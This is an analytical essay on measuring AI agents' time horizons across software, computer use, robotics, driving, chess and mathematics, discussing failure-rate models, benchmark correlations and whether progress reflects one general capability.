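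Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for METR's human testers. Newer models had better values of s but about the same k. If an AI system and a person had equal 50% horizons, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. Ord had noticed a sign of this in 2025. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and over 20% of the 12-hour ones, while a constant failure rate would have meant about 6% of the 12-hour tasks.

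Assuming that the failure rate falls during a task, rather than staying constant, greatly lowers estimates of horizons at high success rates. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. With a falling rate, modeled by a Weibull curve with a shape parameter (k) of 0.6, the 99% horizon would be about 2 minutes. Ord adds that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. He says the data aren't enough to tell which curve is right.

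A k below 1 also means that a large gap in horizons between fields can come from a smaller gap in failure rates. If two fields both have a k of 0.6, a 50-fold gap in horizons requires only about a tenfold difference in failure rates at the same point in a task, because 50^0.6 is about 10. For robots, the 480-fold gap at the upper end of their estimated horizon would require about a 40-fold difference in failure rates.

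However, a mix of easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling failure rate, as Ord himself had pointed out in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of a field's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have one of 1,000 minutes:

| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 93% | 47% |
| 1,000 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% |

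If every task had the same constant failure rate, 75% success at 10 minutes would mean only about 5% at 100 minutes. The average success rate falls much more slowly, even though the failure rate never changes within any task, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy kind.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that whenever the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as in most of METR's results, exactly the same logistic curve can come from a mix of constant failure rates or from failure rates that rise during each task. Measuring the curve more precisely wouldn't show which explanation is right.

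Running a model several times on the same task does provide new information. If each task has its own constant failure rate and hard tasks are equally common at every length, succeeding twice on a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task, so the horizon for succeeding four times out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which the four-out-of-four horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. By Zhao's formula, that implies a k of about 1.6, which means the failure rate rises during a task.

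That conclusion depends on the beginning of a long task being as hard as a short task of the same kind. But when Zhao doubled the number of steps he asked two open models to complete, both became less accurate on the steps that the short and long versions had in common. So we still don't know whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. The half-life is still a convenient way to express a gap, but we can learn little about how agents fail from the value of k.

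### What raises the failure rate

Programs can check answers in software and mathematics, so both fields suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model's successful attempts. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, credits the method with gains in both fields and says it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR fits this explanation. It does not account for computer use in 2025, where horizons were far shorter than in software even though a program could also check the OSWorld tasks. Automatic checking may also make the software horizon look too long, since METR reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

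A shortage of data on robot movements probably helps explain why robots have shorter horizons, but it can't be the only reason. The internet is full of text and code but has no comparable record of how to move a robot's arms. Extra data halved how often Weave's laundry-folding robot needed intervention, which would double its horizon if the robot were equally likely to fail at any point in a task. But GPT-6 Astra was not far behind the best specialized systems on simulated chores, without any training on robot movements.

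Robots are also the classic example of Moravec's paradox. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that computers could do well at intelligence tests and board games long before they could match a small child at seeing and moving. He argued that evolution had refined sensing and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People therefore find seeing and moving easy, although both require a great deal of computation.

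The paradox affects the horizon because the horizon is measured by how long tasks take people. A person attaches a camera to a tripod in seconds, so a robot that can't do it gets a horizon of seconds, however much computation the movement needs. Ord noted that rote calculation has the opposite effect, because it takes people a very long time and computers almost none. The BEHAVIOR results fit the paradox, since robots got better at doing steps in the right order but stayed about as clumsy as before. Driving is the exception, because Tesla's horizon is far longer than any household robot's even though driving depends on seeing and steering.

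Other tasks are hard because the agent has to discover information or notice that it has changed. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents were weakest on tasks where they had to infer unstated facts, keep track of many items or respond to new messages. In Epoch AI's example of email, a model can write a good reply in seconds but may not know whether the recipient wants the job on offer or what the sender and recipient discussed last week. METR's software tasks contain little of this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that they average 3.2 on METR's 16-point messiness scale and that none scores above 8.

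But models can sometimes handle hidden information very well. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, although it had to discover how the network worked. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which the player has to work out the rules. An agent can explore a game or an undefended network by trial and error, but it can't learn a person's preferences that way without bothering them.

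Trying things is also risky when mistakes are permanent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute run in which an agent took 98 actions. Only two changed anything outside the agent's own work, and one of those was a message sent to the wrong person. Nearly all the risk was in those two actions, whereas a constant chance of failure per minute would spread it evenly over the run. Permanent mistakes don't explain the short horizons in computer use, though. An agent can usually correct a wrong entry in a form before submitting it, but the agents in *OSWORLD 2.0* rarely checked their work. In driving, a car needs a higher success rate because a crash can't be undone, but this does little to explain why its 50% horizon is long or short.

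Investment probably explains some of software's lead, because AI companies have concentrated on programming. It may also explain why different models lead in different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall index, 166 to 164, but trails it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Since math and software engineering both have checkable answers, the companies' training choices are a plausible reason for the difference. Driving is again the exception. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and several companies have since spent heavily on the problem, but METR found that Tesla's horizon was doubling only every 20 months.

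None of these explanations accounts for every field, but several can apply at once. A household robot has little training data, difficult movements to make and objects it can drop or spill, while a typical METR software task has none of these problems. In the half-life model, if each handicap raises the failure rate by some factor, their effects multiply. Five handicaps that each tripled the failure rate would shorten the horizon 243-fold, so a horizon hundreds of times shorter doesn't require one enormous obstacle.

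### The case of chess

Chess shows how much longer the horizon in one field can be than in others. Epoch AI describes an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs would have had horizons of hours or days by the early 1990s, and modern programs would have horizons of decades. Epoch AI considers the figure for modern programs probably false, since nobody knows how well people would play with decades to think.

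Besiroglu's conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, and a simple version shows why the results are so extreme. Suppose each doubling of a person's thinking time adds 100 rating points. To match a program rated 1,000 points higher, the person would need ten doublings, which turns three minutes per move into 51 hours. Another 1,000 points would turn that into six years. The program may be only somewhat better at choosing moves, but the horizon becomes enormous because extra thinking time improves a person's play so slowly.

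Chess also lacks nearly every obstacle that raises failure rates elsewhere. The rules are exact, the whole board is visible, the result is easy to check and the program doesn't have to physically move the pieces. Some researchers once thought that solving chess would be a major step toward general intelligence, but a program with a day-long horizon in chess could not do a one-minute computer task. Unlike a chess program, GPT-6 Astra can write software, operate a desktop and control a simulated robot, so today's gaps can be between tasks done by a single model.

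## Whether similar growth rates reflect one general trend

In July 2025, METR found that horizons were doubling every two to six months in most of the fields it compared, with driving the exception at about 20 months. Even without driving, that range is wide, equivalent to anywhere from fourfold to 64-fold growth in a year. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty in the estimates. Even for software, which has the best data, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days (about 3.5 to 5.3 months) for the doubling time since 2023.

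The growth rates could be similar because one general capability raises the horizon in every field, or because developers have improved many separate abilities at roughly the same time. The difference matters most for fields that are far behind. METR suggested that horizons of seconds or minutes could grow to days or weeks within five years. Going from two minutes to 40 hours requires about ten doublings, which would take five years if the horizon doubled every six months, but 17 years at the pace METR found for driving.

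### One capability, many fields

The idea of a single trend can be written as a model:

log₂(horizon in a field) = field constant + field loading × general capability

General capability is one number for each AI system. The field constant sets how long the horizon is at a given level of capability, and the loading is how many times the horizon doubles when capability rises by one unit. If the best systems gain g units a year, then:

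doubling time in months = 12 ÷ (loading × g)

Since g is the same for every field, two fields have equal doubling times only if they have equal loadings. Otherwise, the ratio between their horizons changes over time, even though both depend on the same capability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide numbers for software. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, and compared the result with METR's horizons:

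horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

Dividing 3.69 by ln 2 gives a loading of 5.3 doublings of the software horizon per unit of capability. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 implies a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 implies 3 hours, both close to METR's measurements. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, enough to double the software horizon about every four months.

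At that rate, METR's doubling times would require these loadings:

| Doubling time | Where METR found it in 2025 | Loading required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Fastest of the main group | 10.9 |
| 3 months | Mock AIME | 7.3 |
| 4 months | Software | 5.5 |
| 6 months | Slowest of the main group | 3.6 |
| 20 months | Tesla's driving software | 1.1 |

A single capability with equal loadings across fields therefore fits the 2025 results only roughly, even when driving is excluded. If the loadings can differ, it fits easily, but it would also fit any other set of steady exponential trends, because one can choose each loading to match. Growth rates alone therefore can't test whether such a capability exists. Better tests would check whether models that are strong in one field are also strong in others, and whether growth speeds up in different fields at the same time.

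### The common factor in benchmark scores

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to how many abilities someone has. AI benchmarks are also strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different types.

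These correlations are the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which summarizes a model's benchmark results in one number. It builds on the method of Ho and colleagues, who assumed that:

expected score = σ(a × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a single capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a parameter, *a*, that sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula contains no dates or task lengths. Even so, the resulting capability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond alone.

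Several groups have looked for hidden factors behind the correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to science, mathematics and coding tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and took this partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

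Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies are correlated because both increase with age, and almost any two AI benchmarks will likewise be correlated if the models range from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to remove this effect by adjusting for release dates. Across 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, the adjustment reduced the main factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, but the best estimate still leaves a large common factor among models of the same age.

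However much of the variation across fields a common factor explains, the fields can still improve at different rates, because correlations ignore how much each quantity changes. If one field's horizon doubles ten times while another's doubles once, the two can still be perfectly correlated. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but these can't show whether the fields grow equally fast. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method makes them all rise at the general index's pace.

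### One deep ability or many separate ones

Scores also contain a smaller pattern that the general factor doesn't capture. Epoch AI's second component separates models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Claude's advantage in software had lasted through most generations, while its weakness in mathematics may be shrinking.

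Zhu found further evidence of more than one factor. A single average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variation in four benchmarks of economically useful work, compared with 81% for three factors. The gain is small, and the single average did better with some other prediction methods.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look almost the same in both. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

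Even if there were no single general trend, many fields would share some causes of progress. Companies use the same base models for programming, mathematics and computer use, and they train them with the same growing supply of computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that growth in computing accounts for 54% of the growth in time horizons and better algorithms for 46%, with a plausible range of 31% to 71% for algorithms. Tesla's driving software is a separate system, so its slower growth in 2025 doesn't contradict a general trend among language models, but it does suggest that the trend is limited to them.

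### Did different fields speed up together?

If progress in different fields has a shared cause, a change in that cause should affect progress in all of them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures. Three of them sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's software horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three measures, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

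The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so an acceleration could have been hard to detect.

The agreement among the other three is weaker evidence of a general trend than agreement among three independent fields would be. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and the ECI includes some of the benchmarks in the mathematics index. All three could therefore have accelerated because of reinforcement learning, which works well in these two fields and less well elsewhere. The match between cybersecurity and software is also weaker evidence, because the two fields overlap.

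Some of the best evidence against equal loadings comes from mathematics. Ryan Greenblatt found that horizons doubled only every nine months when models had to answer contest problems without written reasoning, compared with about three months for the mock AIME. In the model above, answering without written reasoning would have about a third of the loading of the mock AIME. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems and human times.

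### Which benchmarks and models count

The fields in METR's comparison are not a random sample, since people may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which makes it easier for developers to train models on similar tasks. METR could not tell whether real work is harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor, which would change only the field constant, or whether AI also improves at it more slowly, which would mean a lower loading.

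Selection could even produce similar doubling times by itself. Ho and colleagues note that most recent benchmarks become too easy within one to two years. Suppose a benchmark's longest tasks take 5 to 50 times as long as its shortest, a range of 2.3 to 5.6 doublings. If the best models' horizon crosses that range in one to two years, it doubles every 2 to 10 months, whatever the field. A field in which AI needed 20 years to cross the same range would probably not have a popular benchmark with regularly updated scores.

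Selection can't explain the software trend, which has lasted for years and covers tasks from one second to many hours. It also can't explain the results from inside OpenAI, where the horizon on tasks that researchers handed to agents doubled about every five months. Those tasks were not a benchmark, but they were still research and coding. Driving was the only field in METR's comparison that did not rely on a benchmark, and its horizon grew the slowest. Selection therefore probably makes progress look more uniform across fields than it is.

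METR also fits its trends only to models that set a new record. The record can only rise, and some records are partly due to luck. Suppose 20 models are released with the same true horizon, and a typical measurement is off by a factor of 1.4. The best of the 20 will appear to have a horizon nearly twice its true length. One false doubling would barely change the estimate for software, where the horizon doubled about five times in the 18 months to September 2026, but it could halve the estimated doubling time in a field with only one real doubling.

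Epoch AI repeated its analysis of four measures with all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including those that did not set records, and its broad conclusions did not change. No similar check exists for computer use or robots. Trend lines through record-setting models also combine models from different companies, so task lengths in two fields can grow at similar rates even if no single model leads in both.

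### When steady gains look exponential

Another objection is that exponential growth in the horizon doesn't mean that the underlying ability is growing exponentially. For example, ten tasks might take people 1, 2, 4, 8 minutes and so on, up to 512 minutes. If a model can do only the first task at the start and gains one more every four months, its progress over three years can be correctly described either as a steady rise from one task to ten or as exponential growth in its horizon from one minute to eight and a half hours.

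A defender of time horizons can reply that time is a meaningful unit, since a two-hour task is twice as much paid work as a one-hour task. Researchers can also test the relationship between time and difficulty, which did not hold for video length. More importantly, the logarithmic scale helps explain why growth looks exponential in many fields, but not why the doubling times should be similar.

Still, equal doubling times can correspond to very different improvements in success rates. Near the horizon, the number of doublings a year equals the yearly gain in log-odds divided by the slope (β). Doubling the horizon every four months therefore requires a yearly gain of 1.8 in log-odds if β is 0.6, as in software, but 4.2 if β is about 1.4, as in programming contests.

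Office work is an extreme example of how doubling times can be similar even when success improves at different speeds. The 2.7-month doubling time from Mertens and colleagues' survey is well within METR's range, but the log-odds of success rose only a fifth as fast as in the software example.

Even within software, equal ratios between time horizons don't mean equal progress. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes humans, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. On all 12 of their measures, this curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a straight line did. On the curve, a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better at tasks of any length than one with a 4-minute horizon, even though its horizon is almost four times as long.

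However, Nguyen and Fithian's results also support a steady underlying trend. They estimated each model's ability from its results on all the software tasks, without converting that ability into time. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure general skill at software tasks well, even where it measures task length poorly.

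That reply covers only software tasks of the lengths METR has tested. Longer software tasks and tasks in other fields may have flat stretches at different lengths, or none. If two fields are at different points on such curves, the same rise in ability will lengthen their horizons by different factors, so the loading in the model would depend on how long the horizon already is.

### Catch-up or regression to the mean

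When Thomas Kwa published his preliminary chart in 2025, one reader noticed that horizons had mostly grown faster in fields where they started shorter. These fields could really be catching up. Developers may turn to a field because their models are bad at it, and those models may have simple faults to fix, such as the inaccurate mouse clicks of early computer-use agents. Fixing such a fault would lengthen the horizon once, without changing how fast it grows afterward.

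The same pattern can also be regression to the mean. If an error makes a field's first measurement too low, the field appears both to start further behind and to grow faster. Suppose two fields really have the same horizon, which grows from 10 minutes to 80 in a year:

| First measurement | Measured start | Measured end | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 minutes | 80 minutes | 4 months |
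| Too low by a factor of two | 5 minutes | 80 minutes | 3 months |
| Too high by a factor of two | 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 6 months |

Errors of this size are common in horizon estimates, so they could explain much of the difference in growth rates between the fields METR studied. LiveCodeBench may be an example, because its trend starts with a small model that may have made the starting point too low.

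To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to identify the lagging fields with one set of measurements and calculate their growth with another. The data on computer use come closest to allowing this. The gap between computer use and software went from 40–100-fold in early 2025 to roughly 30–60-fold in late 2026, which could mean that computer use is catching up slightly. But the 2025 estimate for computer use was so low that it stood out, which makes it more likely to have been an underestimate.

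Real catch-up would also count against equal loadings, because under equal loadings the ratio between two domains' time horizons should stay constant. Computer use supports the strict version of the single trend only to the extent that its horizon grew at the same rate as software's.

### Predictions for the fields that lag

If progress in every field depends equally on one general capability, a lagging field should stay behind software by the same ratio and speed up whenever software does. If some fields depend on that capability more than others, the gap should widen or narrow steadily. If the fields depend on separate abilities, progress in each should depend on how much work developers put into it, and one field could stall while another accelerates.

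| Field | Growth in the latest results | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 4.5–5.4 doublings in 18 months, versus about 5.3 for software | Equal loadings |
| Cybersecurity | Doubling every 4.7 months, versus 4.2 for software | Equal loadings, but the fields overlap |
| Household robots | Doubling every 1.6–9 months | Too uncertain to say |
| Tesla's driving software | Doubling about every 6 months, after about 2 years per doubling | Causes specific to driving |
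| Work that depends on judgment | No successes to measure | Too little data to say |

Computer use is the most informative case, and its horizon grew at roughly the same rate as the software horizon. But it also passed through the range between 2 and 30 minutes. If difficulty rises as little with task length in that range as it does in software, a single rising capability should have made the computer-use horizon grow faster than the software horizon. Either difficulty rises more steeply in that range for computer use, or the underlying ability improved more slowly than in software. The horizon estimates are too rough to tell which.

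AISI's earlier estimate put growth in cybersecurity at about half the pace of software, so the result there could easily have been different. Newer models exceeded AISI's trends, which could reflect faster general progress or an advance specific to security.

Driving fits a general trend less well. The recent acceleration happened almost entirely between two versions of Tesla's software, so improvements to that software are a more likely cause than progress in language models. If the length of driving tasks kept doubling every six months through several more versions, shared causes such as cheaper computing would become more plausible.

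The performance of robots, rather than their growth rate, gives some evidence of a deep general ability. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, came close to matching systems built for household chores, which would be unexpected if abilities were entirely separate, although it had help from human demonstrations.

The two explanations differ most on judgment, where horizons are least informative. The lack of any successes in METR's and Epoch AI's trials could reflect either stagnation or a fast-growing horizon that is still too short. At a slope of 0.6, a model whose horizon is a fiftieth of a task's length succeeds about 3% of the time. If the horizon doubled twice, the success rate would still be only about 10%, so a trial with a handful of tasks could easily record no successes both before and after that growth.
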